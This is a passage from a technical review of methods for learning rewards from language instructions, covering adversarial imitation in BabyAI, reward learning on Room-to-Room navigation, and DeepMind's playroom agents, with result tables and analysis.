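Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, had built the platform to measure how much data an agent needs to learn a language. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it, as symbols for the type and color of each object. A grammar generates the instructions, a scripted bot provides the demonstrations, and a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. Żołna and colleagues used three tasks that take place in a single room and require language:

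- GoToLocal has instructions such as "go to the yellow key", in a room with other objects.
- PickupLoc can also identify an object by its location relative to the agent's starting position, as in "pick up a box in front of you".
- PutNextLocal has instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key".

The final state isn't always enough to judge these tasks. After the agent has turned around, nothing in its view shows which box was in front of it at the start. Moving the ball next to the key and moving the key next to the ball both leave the two side by side, but only one follows the instruction. The discriminator therefore has a memory and takes the complete trajectory $\tau$ and the instruction as input. The agent receives one reward, $-\log(1-D(c,\tau))$, at the end of each episode.

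The agent ends an episode by choosing a special "done" action. The researchers added the same action to the end of every demonstration.

### Removing the successes with an oracle

To measure the harm from false negatives, Żołna and colleagues first trained GAIL with a filter that used the true reward to remove every successful attempt from the negative examples. The agent still trained only on the discriminator's output. They call this oracle filtering. It is a diagnostic, because anyone with the true reward could train the agent on it directly.

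The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of false negatives, because the filter also guarantees that every remaining negative example is a real failure. This is equivalent to having a correct label for every attempt. An improvement therefore shows how much better GAIL could do with perfect labels, and a practical method might not achieve all of it.

### Pairing behavior with the wrong instruction

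The practical method, which the researchers call fake conditioning, replaces the instruction on each attempt with a different one, $\tilde c$, drawn at random. The discriminator then minimizes

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim\mathcal{B},\ \tilde c \neq c}\big[-\log(1-D(\tilde c,\tau))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D(c,\tau)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ again holds the agent's attempts and $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations. Only the discriminator sees the mismatched instruction. The agent still acts on the original one and receives its reward for that.

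If the agent in the corridor is told to "go to the red door" and does so, GAIL would use this success as a negative example. Fake conditioning instead pairs the walk with "go to the blue door", an instruction it really does fail to follow. AGILE gets real failures only from the agent's mistakes, but mismatched instructions provide plenty of them even when the agent is skilled.

Some mismatches are too easy to detect. If the room has no blue ball, the discriminator can reject "go to the blue ball" from the first image and ignore everything the agent does. The agent's real instructions always name objects that are present, so a discriminator that had learned only to check for the object would accept any behavior, including standing still.

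For this reason, Żołna and colleagues added a second discriminator, the completion detector (their "Done Detector"). Its positive examples are complete demonstrations, and its negative examples are the same demonstrations cut short, all with their original instructions. The object is present in both, so its presence can't be used to tell them apart. The negative examples are labeled correctly because the demonstrator had not yet finished when the demonstration was cut.

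The detector is not enough on its own, because it gets no examples of a demonstrator going to the wrong object. The two discriminators therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses. They are two outputs of one network, and the agent's reward is the average of their rewards.

### Results with few demonstrations

Żołna and colleagues first found that behavioral cloning needed between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations, depending on the task, to succeed in more than 99% of episodes. They then compared the methods using that full number, 1/8 of it and 1/64 of it, so the smallest sets contained about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs.

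| Task | Share of demonstrations | Cloning | Plain GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering | Mismatched instructions and completion detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| | 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| | all | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| | 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| | all | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
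| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| | 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| | all | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Plain GAIL did worse than cloning in seven of the nine comparisons. It did better only in two PutNextLocal comparisons, one of them by just 0.1 points. With different negative examples, the same general approach beat cloning by more than 30 points on every task when demonstrations were scarce, so the choice of negative examples determined which approach did better. A researcher who had tried only plain GAIL would have concluded that learning a reward wasn't worth the effort.

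The result also qualifies Ho and Ermon's finding, from tasks without instructions, that GAIL does better than cloning with little data. In BabyAI, the objects and the instruction change between episodes, so a few thousand demonstrations cover only a small part of what the agent will face.

Oracle filtering improved on plain GAIL in every comparison. On GoToLocal and PickupLoc, it brought GAIL close to perfect with 1/64 of the demonstrations, which suggests that false negatives were the main obstacle there. The paper states that oracle filtering solves all the levels with one eighth of the demonstrations, but its results show 93.1% for PutNextLocal, below the 99% that counts as solving a task.

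On PutNextLocal, mismatched instructions did better than oracle filtering, even though the oracle had access to the true reward. One possible reason, which Żołna and colleagues did not test, is that removing false negatives doesn't teach the discriminator what the instruction means. Many of the remaining failures may be clumsy or aimless, and the discriminator can reject those without relying much on the instruction. To reject a competent attempt paired with the wrong instruction, it has to check which object should go next to which.

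The exact scores for unsolved tasks are not very stable. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)* (2020) is a two-page account of the same work. In it, plain GAIL scored 64.6% on GoToLocal with the smallest set, 12 points higher than in the full paper, and oracle filtering scored 84.2% on PutNextLocal, compared with 66.7% in the full paper. But plain GAIL still trailed cloning in eight of nine comparisons, and mismatched instructions still beat both by a wide margin.

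### Which negative examples mattered

The researchers also tried mismatched instructions on the expert's demonstrations, leaving the agent's attempts out of the discriminator's training. And they tested another extra discriminator, which compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's but receives a blank in place of the instruction. Its purpose is to keep the agent's behavior close to what the main discriminator has seen. These are the results with 1/64 of the demonstrations:

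| Negative examples for the main discriminator | Extra discriminator | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's attempts, mismatched instructions | none | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| | completion detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| | blank instruction | 64.2 | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Demonstrations, mismatched instructions | none | 89.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| | completion detector | 99.4 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
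| | blank instruction | 94.5 | 88.9 | 37.6 |

Most of the improvement over plain GAIL came from the mismatched instructions, which raised the agent's success rate on GoToLocal from 52.3% to 90.3%. The completion detector added another 8.6 points.

The discriminator with a blank instruction reintroduces false negatives because it treats all the agent's successes as failures. Adding it to mismatched instructions on the agent's attempts reduced success on every task. Adding it to mismatched instructions on the demonstrations improved results on two tasks and greatly worsened them on the third. Żołna and colleagues suspect that false negatives made the discriminator do worse than the completion detector. These results support the diagnosis from oracle filtering without using the true reward for training.

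Neither a discriminator trained with mismatched demonstrations nor the completion detector depends on the agent, so both could be trained by ordinary supervised learning before the agent takes its first step. Developers could stop training when accuracy on held-out demonstrations begins to fall. The reward would then be fixed, as it must be to re-optimize an agent in a new environment. Żołna and colleagues left such pretraining to future work.

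But a discriminator that has seen only expert behavior is easy to exploit. An agent trained using mismatched demonstrations, with the full set of demonstrations and no completion detector, succeeded in only 53.1% of PutNextLocal episodes, compared with 94.9% for plain GAIL. Żołna and colleagues think the agent had found behavior that the discriminator wrongly scored high, much like the robot whose odd arm movement satisfied its success classifier. Adding the completion detector raised the success rate to 99.6%.

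The amount of data cannot fully explain the 53.1%, since the same method reached 97.9% with one eighth of the demonstrations. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so one or two failed runs could have lowered it. Such unreliability would still be a problem for users, because a reward that usually works can fail without warning.

Incomplete demonstrations helped only as negative examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained plain GAIL on both complete and incomplete trajectories, labeling the expert's incomplete ones as positive. With the full set of demonstrations, success on PutNextLocal fell from 94.9% to 85.0%, and it also fell on the other two tasks. The start of a good demonstration can look like the start of a failed attempt, so labeling it positive makes it harder for the discriminator to distinguish success from failure.

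A single-task experiment suggests that training on other instructions can help even an agent that needs to follow only one. When the task was always to go to a red ball, plain GAIL with the smallest set of demonstrations succeeded in 78.5% of episodes, and oracle filtering raised this to 99.7%. Instructions can't be mismatched when there is only one, so Żołna and colleagues trained an agent on the GoToLocal demonstrations and tested it on the red ball task. It succeeded in 98.9% of episodes. According to *Go To Local*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for GoToLocal, the instructions combine six colors with three types of object. If the demonstrations covered these 18 combinations equally, only about 110 demonstrations involved a red ball.

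### The "done" action

The method also depended heavily on the "done" action ending the episode, which has nothing to do with negative examples. When "done" no longer ended the episode, the success rate with one eighth of the demonstrations fell from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal, from 99.2% to 47.3% on PickupLoc and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal.

Żołna and colleagues explain that ending episodes early gives the agent more episodes for the same number of steps. They stopped all training after 48 hours, so part of the drop may reflect slower learning. Another possible cause is that the discriminator rejects successes because of what the agent does afterward. If an episode always runs to its time limit, an agent that succeeds early has to fill the remaining steps, and its trajectory no longer resembles a demonstration that stops on completion.

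All the methods in the main comparison used the "done" action, so that action doesn't explain why mismatched instructions beat plain GAIL. But it does require demonstrations that show where each task ends. The bot's recordings stop exactly when the task is complete, whereas a video of a person setting a table may continue after the table is set.

### What the reward saved, and what it cost

The reward-learning agents needed fewer demonstrations, but they also practiced in the environment, which cloning does not require. Żołna and colleagues don't report how many practice episodes their agents used. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning with the true reward took about a million episodes to solve GoToLocal and more than two million to solve PutNextLocal. Żołna and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and settings, with a reward that also came only at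 the end of an episode, so their agents probably practiced about as much. In a fast simulator, this practice is a good substitute for 120,000 demonstrations, but a physical robot could not practice a million times in someone's kitchen.

There are other ways to reduce the number of demonstrations cloning needs. When Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had the bot provide new demonstrations only for episodes in which the cloned policy had failed, GoToLocal needed about 100,000 demonstrations instead of 148,000 to 193,000. Improving the network helped more. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) changed how the policy represents and processes visual input, and cloning then solved GoToLocal with 50,000 demonstrations.

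Because of this improvement, the 64-fold saving would be somewhat smaller if measured against the best cloned policy, but there would still be an advantage. With 5,000 demonstrations, the improved policy succeeded in only 84.2% of GoToLocal episodes, 60.3% of PickupLoc episodes and 12.5% of PutNextLocal episodes. The method combining mismatched instructions with the completion detector had reached at least 96.5% on all three with a similar number of demonstrations or fewer, using the older network.

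Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that data requirements would have to fall at least a thousandfold before learning from a human teacher became realistic. A 64-fold reduction is substantial progress toward that. A person could record 2,000 demonstrations of reaching an object, though this would be tedious for such a simple task.

The experiments don't test whether a reward transfers better than a policy. The agents were trained and tested in rooms from the same generator, and each reward was used only with the agent that had trained alongside it. Cloning did worse here because it had too few examples of a familiar kind of room, whereas in the simulated houses of Fu and colleagues it also had to handle new layouts.

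### When instructions overlap

Mismatched instructions and demonstrations are easy to create in BabyAI. In GoToLocal, an agent that has gone to the yellow key has fulfilled one of the 18 instructions, and each of the other 17 names a different kind of object, so a randomly drawn replacement instruction almost certainly gives a real failure. Instructions overlap more in PickupLoc, where "pick up a box in front of you" and "pick up the red box" can refer to the same box.

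The method can tolerate some overlap in meaning between instructions. Suppose all 18 instructions are equally common and the agent has become as good as the expert. An ideal discriminator would give a success a score of 1/(1 + 1/17) = 0.94 if one of the other 17 instructions meant the same as the current one, and 0.68 if eight of them did. Unlike the error in GAIL, this error depends on the language and does not keep growing as the agent produces more successes. In a home, however, "clear the table", "put the dishes away" and "tidy up the kitchen" can all describe the same behavior, so randomly swapping such requests would often produce a false negative.

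Descriptions written by people already posed this problem in 2019. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, collected 6,870 descriptions of three-second clips from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They trained a network to predict whether a description matched the actions in a clip, using only how often each action occurred. Some negative examples paired a clip with a random description of another clip. Others paired a description with made-up action frequencies, which may be easy for a network to distinguish from real play.

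Many clips must show similar behavior, such as walking left, and neighboring clips share frames, so some of the swapped descriptions were probably correct. Still, averaged over 15 tasks, agents completed 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps with the language reward and 903 without it. With the reward, they learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one.

But these agents also received the true reward for reaching the goal. Goyal and colleagues added the language reward as a shaping term, in a form they prove does not change the optimal policy. A mistaken score could therefore slow the agent down but could not make the wrong behavior optimal, as it can when the agent's only reward comes from a discriminator.

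## Navigation instructions written by people (2020)

Instructions written by people overlap in meaning, leave things out and describe the same behavior in different words. Zhou and Small designed LangGoalIRL to learn rewards from such instructions and tested it on routes through scanned buildings. The method generates a new instruction that fits what the agent did, which gives an extra example of success, whereas Żołna and colleagues had paired the agent's behavior with a wrong instruction to create an example of failure.

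### The Room-to-Room data

The routes come from Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset that Anderson, Wu and colleagues released in 2018. It covers 90 real buildings, including homes, offices, churches and hotels. At each fixed viewpoint, the agent receives 36 photographs that together show its surroundings, and it either moves to one of up to 13 neighboring viewpoints or stops. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three meters of the goal.

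The dataset's creators picked pairs of viewpoints, computed the shortest path between them and kept 7,189 routes. For each route, three Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a set of directions. The 21,567 instructions average 29 words. The training vocabulary has 991 words, compared with 12 in AGILE's main task. Writers mentioned different landmarks for the same route. On one route, the first writer told the agent to stop beside a purple wall, the second mentioned green sofas and window panes, and the third described a doorway to the right of a TV.

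Many of these instructions describe the route turn by turn, which weakens the case for learning a reward instead of a policy. A reward for such a route must also depend on where the agent has been. Zhou and Small therefore defined the state as a recurrent network's summary of everything the agent has seen so far. They trained this network by behavioral cloning and then froze it.

The training set has 14,025 instructions from 61 buildings. One validation set has 1,020 new instructions for the same buildings ("seen"), and another has 2,349 instructions for 11 other buildings ("unseen").

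### A discriminator with a reward inside it

LangGoalIRL builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018. AIRL trains a discriminator against a policy, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a fixed form. With the instruction $c$ added, it is

$$D(s,a,s',c) = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s',c)}{\exp f(s,a,s',c) + \pi(a \mid s,c)}.$$

The current policy gives the action's probability, $\pi(a \mid s,c)$, so only $f$ has to be learned. If the expert and the agent reach a state equally often, then in the best possible discriminator $\exp f$ equals the probability that the expert takes the action in that state.

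Suppose that in cell 3 of the two-door corridor, under "go to the red door", the expert steps left 90% of the time and the agent 50%. The ideal $D$ for a step left is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, so $f$ is log 0.9, or −0.1. For a step right, $D$ is 0.17 and $f$ is −2.3. Once the agent behaves like the expert, $D$ is ½ for both steps, as in GAIL, and no longer distinguishes them, but $f$ is still −0.1 for left and −2.3 for right.

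This also reduces the harm from false negatives. As the agent improves, $D$ falls for its successes, as in AGILE, but the rising $\pi$ in the denominator accounts for the drop, so $f$ does not have to change. The correction is inexact in LangGoalIRL because its negative examples also include attempts by earlier versions of the policy.

$f$ itself is not yet a reward for finishing the task. The first step left only takes the agent to cell 2, which earns nothing, but $f$ favors it because it leads toward the door. AIRL therefore divides $f$ into two parts:

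$$f(s,a,s',c) = g(s,a,c) + \gamma\, h(s',c) - h(s,c).$$

The terms with $h$ have the same form as the shaping term that Fu and colleagues added to help DQN. If $h$ is higher in cell 2 than in cell 3, these terms can explain the preference for stepping left, and $g$ can stay at zero until the agent reaches the door. Only $g$ then serves as the reward. Training may not divide $f$ this way, however, and AIRL guarantees transfer only for rewards that depend on the state alone, while this $g$ also depends on the action.

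To combine the words with the scene, $g$ uses attention, a weighted average of the instruction's words whose weights depend on the current state, so the word "fireplace" can count for more when a fireplace is in view.

The policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action and maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. SAC reuses the attempts in its replay buffer, rescoring them with the current $g$ each time. The discriminator takes its negative examples from the same buffer, paired with the instructions the agent was following.

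### A generator that describes routes

The instruction generator learns from the same human-written pairs in the opposite direction, from route to instruction. Because people describe one route in several ways, it also receives a random vector $z$, and different values of $z$ can produce different instructions for the same route. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tau, c)}\big[\log p(c \mid z, \tau)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid \tau)\big).$$

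The expectation is high when the generator gives the human's instruction a high probability. During training, a helper network $q$ infers $z$ from both the route and the human's instruction. The second term measures the difference between two distributions and keeps these values of $z$ close to the ones the generator can draw from the route alone, since it will have no human instruction later.

LangGoalIRL uses the generator in three ways:

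- It writes two more instructions for each expert route, and these join the human-written ones as demonstrations.
- It writes an instruction for each route the agent takes, and the discriminator receives the relabeled route as a positive example.
- It supplies new practice instructions. The agent tries to follow the generated instructions, the generator describes the resulting routes, and those descriptions become further practice instructions.

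Half of the discriminator's positive examples come from expert routes and half from relabeled ones. The agent's practice instructions also come half from the expert data and half from its own relabeled routes.

If an agent told to go to the kitchen ends up in the bathroom, its route is a negative example when paired with that instruction, but a positive one when paired with a generated instruction such as "walk down the hallway and stop in the bathroom". The photographs and actions are the same in both examples, so the discriminator can tell them apart only by the words.

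This works only if the descriptions are accurate, because a wrong description makes a failure count as a success. About 80% of the words in the generated instructions for seen buildings also appear in the human ones, but only 26% of the three-word sequences do. These figures measure shared wording, and an accurate description can use different words. But some of the differences are errors. In one of Zhou and Small's examples, the human's route leads through a bedroom into a bathroom, but the generated instruction leaves out the bedroom.

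### Results after a million steps

Each method that learned by practice took one million steps in the simulator. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight runs for every method except the last.

| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| LC-RL, sampled training | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| LangGoalIRL without the generator | 44.9 | 30.8 |
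| LangGoalIRL | 53.0 | 35.7 |
| LangGoalIRL, further practice in the unseen buildings | – | 49.1 |
| Supervised system with more information | 62.1 | 64.5 |

Without the generator, IRL beat cloning by less than one point in either set of buildings, even after a million steps of practice. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about one point, though Zhou and Small see it as a benefit of IRL.

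The full method beat cloning by 8.5 points in seen buildings and 5.7 in unseen ones. It also trained on generated instructions that the cloned policy never received, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a reward. A cloned policy trained on the same generated pairs would have been a fairer baseline.

The LC-RL result is weak evidence about the original method, because Zhou and Small had to replace its exact planner, which could not handle these buildings, with AIRL and SAC. The resulting version is the same as LangGoalIRL without the generator, except that it has no attention over the words. This difference alone lowered its score by about nine points in each set of buildings. Zhou and Small suggest that AGILE did badly because its rewards are either 0 or 1 and rarely 1.

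### When the discriminator recognizes the writer

Zhou and Small also tested every combination of the generator's three uses in the seen buildings:

| Extra instructions for expert routes | Relabeled agent routes as positives | New practice instructions | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 44.9 |
| yes | no | no | 45.0 |
| no | yes | no | 42.7 |
| no | no | yes | 39.9 |
| yes | yes | no | 50.4 |
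| yes | no | yes | 44.4 |
| no | yes | yes | 50.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 53.0 |

Relabeled routes raised the success rate only when combined with another use of the generator. On their own, they lowered it to 42.7%, because generated sentences then appeared only among the positive examples. The discriminator learned to recognize these sentences and gave them high scores whatever the agent did, so half of the positive examples gave it no information about which behavior was right.

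Either of the other uses removes this shortcut. If the agent also practices on generated instructions, its attempts enter the buffer paired with those instructions, so generated sentences also appear among the negative examples. BabyAI's discriminators had a similar shortcut when the object named in a mismatched instruction was missing.

The shortcut reduced success far more when the policy learned from relabeled routes as well. Hindsight experience replay, an existing technique, stores an agent's failed attempt a second time, labeled as an attempt at what the agent did achieve. Alone, it raised success slightly, to 46.4%. Combined only with relabeled positives, it reduced success to 10.1%. The discriminator gave high scores to any behavior paired with a generated instruction, and the policy trained directly on those scores.

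Adding only new practice instructions also reduced success, to 39.9%. The discriminator had no positive examples with generated sentences, and Zhou and Small conclude that it could not properly score attempts to follow them. In these experiments, additional practice helped an agent only when its reward model had learned to score attempts at the new instructions.

### Moving into a new building

Zhou and Small then let the agent practice in the 11 unseen buildings without using any demonstrations or instructions from there. They first used behavioral cloning to train a policy that imitates the demonstrators' movements but ignores instructions. They sampled 15,000 routes from this policy in the new buildings, and the generator produced an instruction for each one. LangGoalIRL then trained the agent's policy and the discriminator for another million steps, treating these pairs as expert demonstrations.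 Success on the human-written instructions for these buildings rose from 35.7% to 49.1%.

The reward learned in the old buildings may have produced the gain by guiding practice in the new ones, which would support the fruit-bowl argument. Or the gain may have come from the 15,000 self-made demonstrations, which show the new rooms together with sentences describing them.

Self-made demonstrations from the cloned walker worked better than routes from random exploration. With random routes, success after the same amount of practice was 34.7%, slightly below where it had started. With 5,000 random routes it fell to 27.4%, while 5,000 routes from the cloned walker raised it to 45.2%. Practice starting from the old reward was evidently not enough, and the result depended on the quality of the demonstrations. However, poor demonstrations also train the discriminator badly, so this comparison does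 not isolate the old reward's contribution.

Two further experiments would have settled the question. One would freeze the reward before the agent enters the new buildings, as Bahdanau and colleagues did in their grid with immovable blocks. The other would train the agent to imitate the 15,000 self-made demonstrations directly, without a reward. In the seen buildings, adding 15,000 self-made routes raised success only from 53.0% to 53.8%, so the benefit seems to have come from getting to know unfamiliar places.

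The supervised system in the last row of the results table, by Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), had privileged information during training. It received the best next action at every viewpoint it reached, including after mistakes, and could generate extra data from every shortest path in a building. Zhou and Small say that without such information it would do no better than their cloning baseline. In other published comparisons, the same system scores 62% in seen buildings and 52% in unseen ones, so the table's 64.5% probably comes from a version that had explored the unseen buildings beforehand. If so, it is fairer to compare it with LangGoalIRL's 49.1% rather than its 35.7%.

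### Other rewards learned from the same pairs

An earlier navigation system comes closer to testing a frozen reward. In *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the instruction from the route, much like Zhou and Small's generator. The reward was the probability $p(c \mid \tau)$ of reconstructing the agent's instruction from its route, adjusted for the instruction's length. Training the model requires no negative examples because the probabilities of all possible sentences for a route add up to 1, so making the human's sentence more likely leaves less probability for the others.

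The agent started from a cloned policy and also received a programmed reward for getting closer to the goal and stopping near it. Cloning alone reached 37.7% in unseen buildings. The programmed reward raised this to 40.6%, and the learned reward raised it further to 42.5%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues then let the agent practice in the unseen buildings without the programmed reward. It made several attempts at each instruction, kept the one the frozen model scored highest and learned to imitate it. Success rose from 42.5% to 61.3%. The same procedure in the training buildings shortened the agent's routes but left success almost unchanged, at 42.8%. Here a reward learned in one set of buildings did help an agent learn in another, but the agent practiced on instructions from its test set, while LangGoalIRL had to generate its own.

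The frozen model's scores were still an imprecise guide to where to stop. In one example, the agent followed the directions correctly but failed to recognize the laundry room and stopped 5.5 meters from the goal. This attempt scored 0.54, slightly more than the 0.53 for a fully successful attempt at another instruction. The agent's route matched all but the last few words of its instruction.

Wang, Wu and Shen (2020), in *Soft Expert Reward Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, also did without negative examples. Their method, SERL, starts with a network $\psi$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network $\phi$ learns to predict the output of $\psi$, but only for demonstrated combinations $x$ of view, instruction and action. It should predict well for combinations like those and badly for others, so the reward is

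$$r(x) = \begin{cases} +2 & \text{if } \lVert \phi(x) - \psi(x) \rVert^2 \le \text{threshold} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The contrast depends on the second network predicting poorly outside the demonstrations. This is fragile, because a network that generalizes too well would predict accurately everywhere and reward everything. Wang, Wu and Shen gave $\phi$ less capacity than $\psi$ to prevent overfitting. Such a method has more difficulty detecting a familiar path paired with the wrong instruction than an unfamiliar movement, because the path and the instruction each resemble ones in the demonstrations.

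SERL, too, kept behavioral cloning and a programmed distance reward. Adding the learned reward raised success in unseen buildings from 49% to 52% and left it at 66% in seen ones. A further reward for the agent's own estimate of its progress raised success to 56% in unseen buildings and 69% in seen ones. In both systems, adding the learned reward to a programmed one raised success by two or three percentage points in unseen buildings and barely changed it in seen ones.

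None of these methods trained on near misses. A randomly swapped R2R instruction usually describes a different building, so a model can reject it because the rooms don't match. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021) describes a model that judges whether an instruction fits a route. Its training data included harder negative examples, made by swapping directions or objects within an instruction or by reversing the route. Translating instructions into another language and back added positive examples, for a total of 110,601. A reward model trained this way would have to distinguish "left" from "right", but this model was meant to grade instructions, not to train agents.

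### Room-to-Room in 2025 and 2026

Success on R2R has since reached the human level. People who follow its instructions reach the goal 86% of the time. The navigator in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached 85% in the test buildings and 86% in the unseen validation buildings, where LangGoalIRL had scored 35.7%. The newer navigator uses much stronger image networks than LangGoalIRL and no learned reward.

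Most of its training data came from an instruction generator. A generated instruction and its route stayed in the data if the navigator, following the instruction, closely retraced the route. The best of these pairs trained a better generator, which rewrote the rejected instructions for the next round. Before the final fine-tuning, success in the unseen validation buildings rose from 82.4% to 84.4% over three rounds. LangGoalIRL had no such check on its generated instructions, and the check seems to matter. Wang, Li and colleagues found that training on an older set of 4.9 million generated instructions gave 63.9%, compared with 65.9% for 14,000 human-written ones.

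Relabeling the agent's own routes was meant to improve the discriminator, but it has also been used without one. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026), a large vision-language model describes each route the agent takes, and the agent then learns to imitate its own actions with that description as the instruction. The method weights each example by a score for how well the description matches the images, so doubtful descriptions have less influence.

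Several recent systems follow cloning with reinforcement learning on a programmed reward. In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) call imitation the mainstream approach and improve an imitation-trained navigator with a reward based on its final distance from the goal and the length of its route. Their system, NavGRPO, makes several attempts at each instruction and shifts the policy toward the better ones. Reinforcement learning without prior imitation reached only 64.3%.

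Other recent work uses a continuous version of R2R, in which the agent moves 25 centimeters or turns 15 degrees at a time instead of jumping between viewpoints. *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.7% success on this version, and *GlanceNav* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.9% without outside training data. Both systems are trained first with cloning, then with DAgger, and finally with reinforcement learning. In DAgger, the agent acts for itself and an expert supplies corrections for the situations it gets into. The table gives success in unseen buildings before and after reinforcement learning.

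| System | Version of R2R | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavGRPO | Viewpoints | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| GlanceNav | Continuous | 63.7 | 71.9 |
| SimpleVLN | Continuous | 69.2 | 76.7 |

A fourth system, in *Revisiting Topological Graphs for Macro Action based Closed-loop Reinforcement Learning* (2026), improved in the same way, from 65.1% to 68.1% on the continuous version. These gains are evidence for practicing on a reward after cloning, but not for learning that reward from language.

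SimpleVLN shows why a programmed reward is enough for navigation. Hong and colleagues choose a start and a goal in a training building, then have a language model write an instruction for the route between them. Since they already know the goal's position, the reward can be 1 if the agent stops within three meters of it and 0 otherwise. LangGoalIRL did not use goal positions, although the dataset contains them. This reward wouldn't work for tasks like setting a table or tidying a room, which have no single goal position.

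A reward for the final position also ignores how the agent got there. Wang, Huang and colleagues had objected that an agent could wander to the goal by chance and still count as successful. This was not much of a problem in SimpleVLN's results. The reward depended only on where the agent stopped, but reinforcement learning also improved how closely the agent followed the described route. On a related dataset whose English instructions average about 100 words, the score for this rose from 67.0 to 79.8 out of 100.

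## Learning from people interacting in a simulated room (2020–2021)

In Room-to-Room, people wrote the instructions but a program computed the routes. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind recorded pairs of people in a simulated playroom, one giving an instruction and the other carrying it out. The researchers trained agents on these recordings with behavioral cloning, an adversarial reward and two auxiliary tasks, and measured how much each added. A year later, the same group dropped the adversarial reward.

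### One person asks, another acts

Each episode took place in a newly generated room with toys and furniture in random positions. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something". The setter looked around and typed an instruction or question that suited the room. The other player, the solver, saw this message but not the prompt, and had up to two minutes to act or answer.

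The prompts controlled the mix of tasks, while the setters, who were paid contractors, chose the wording. The 610,608 episodes contain 320,144 different setter messages, averaging 7.5 words. The paper reports a total of about two years of interaction. This probably counts both players' time, since episodes averaging 55 seconds add up to about 13 months.

Success was hard to define because real requests could be ambiguous. One setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", probably meaning a red airplane. The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard beside the table, which also fit the request. Solvers made mistakes too. Raters who watched the recordings judged about 93% of the instruction-following episodes successful.

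### Matching instructions to images

The agent received the typed message and a small image of the solver's view, and it controlled a mouse, movement keys and a text output. It learned from the recordings by behavioral cloning. But people seldom grab an object or type a word, so the recorded actions alone teach a network little about what an object such as a duck looks like.

The first auxiliary task, language matching, gives it feedback at every step. A classifier attached to the agent's network estimates the probability $M(v,c)$ that an image $v$ and an instruction $c$ come from the same episode. For a batch of $B$ recordings, it minimizes

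$$L_{\text{match}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\Big[\log M(v_n, c_n) + \log\big(1 - M(v_n, c_{n+1})\big)\Big],$$

where $c_{n+1}$ is the instruction from the next recording in the batch. If the instruction is "lift a red robot", something red is probably near the center of the solver's view, and the network has to notice this to score well.

The BabyAI experiments used the same kind of mismatched instruction to train a reward. Here, the classifier's output only changes which image features the network learns to represent, and the agent never receives it as a reward.

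The other auxiliary task is to predict whether an object of a given color, such as a yellow duck, is in view. The simulator supplies the correct answers during training, so outside a simulator the task would need labeled images.

### A discriminator that watches one second at a time

The adversarial reward came from a variant of GAIL. Its discriminator received about one second of the solver's view and the setter's message, but not the actions, because cloning already taught the agent which actions to take.

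The discriminator's positive examples are clips of human solvers. Its negative examples are clips of the agent acting as solver, each paired with the instruction the agent was following. Clips in which the agent succeeds are therefore wrongly labeled as negative, and the training used neither AGILE's filter nor mismatched instructions to correct for this.

Mismatched instructions still influenced the discriminator indirectly, because Abramson and colleagues also trained it on language matching. They weighted the adversarial loss at only one hundredth of the matching loss to stop the discriminator from memorizing incidental details of the human recordings, such as the exact color of a patch of pixels. For the same reason, they randomly cropped, rotated and distorted its input images. When a discriminator began to reject human recordings it had not trained on, the agent usually performed poorly.

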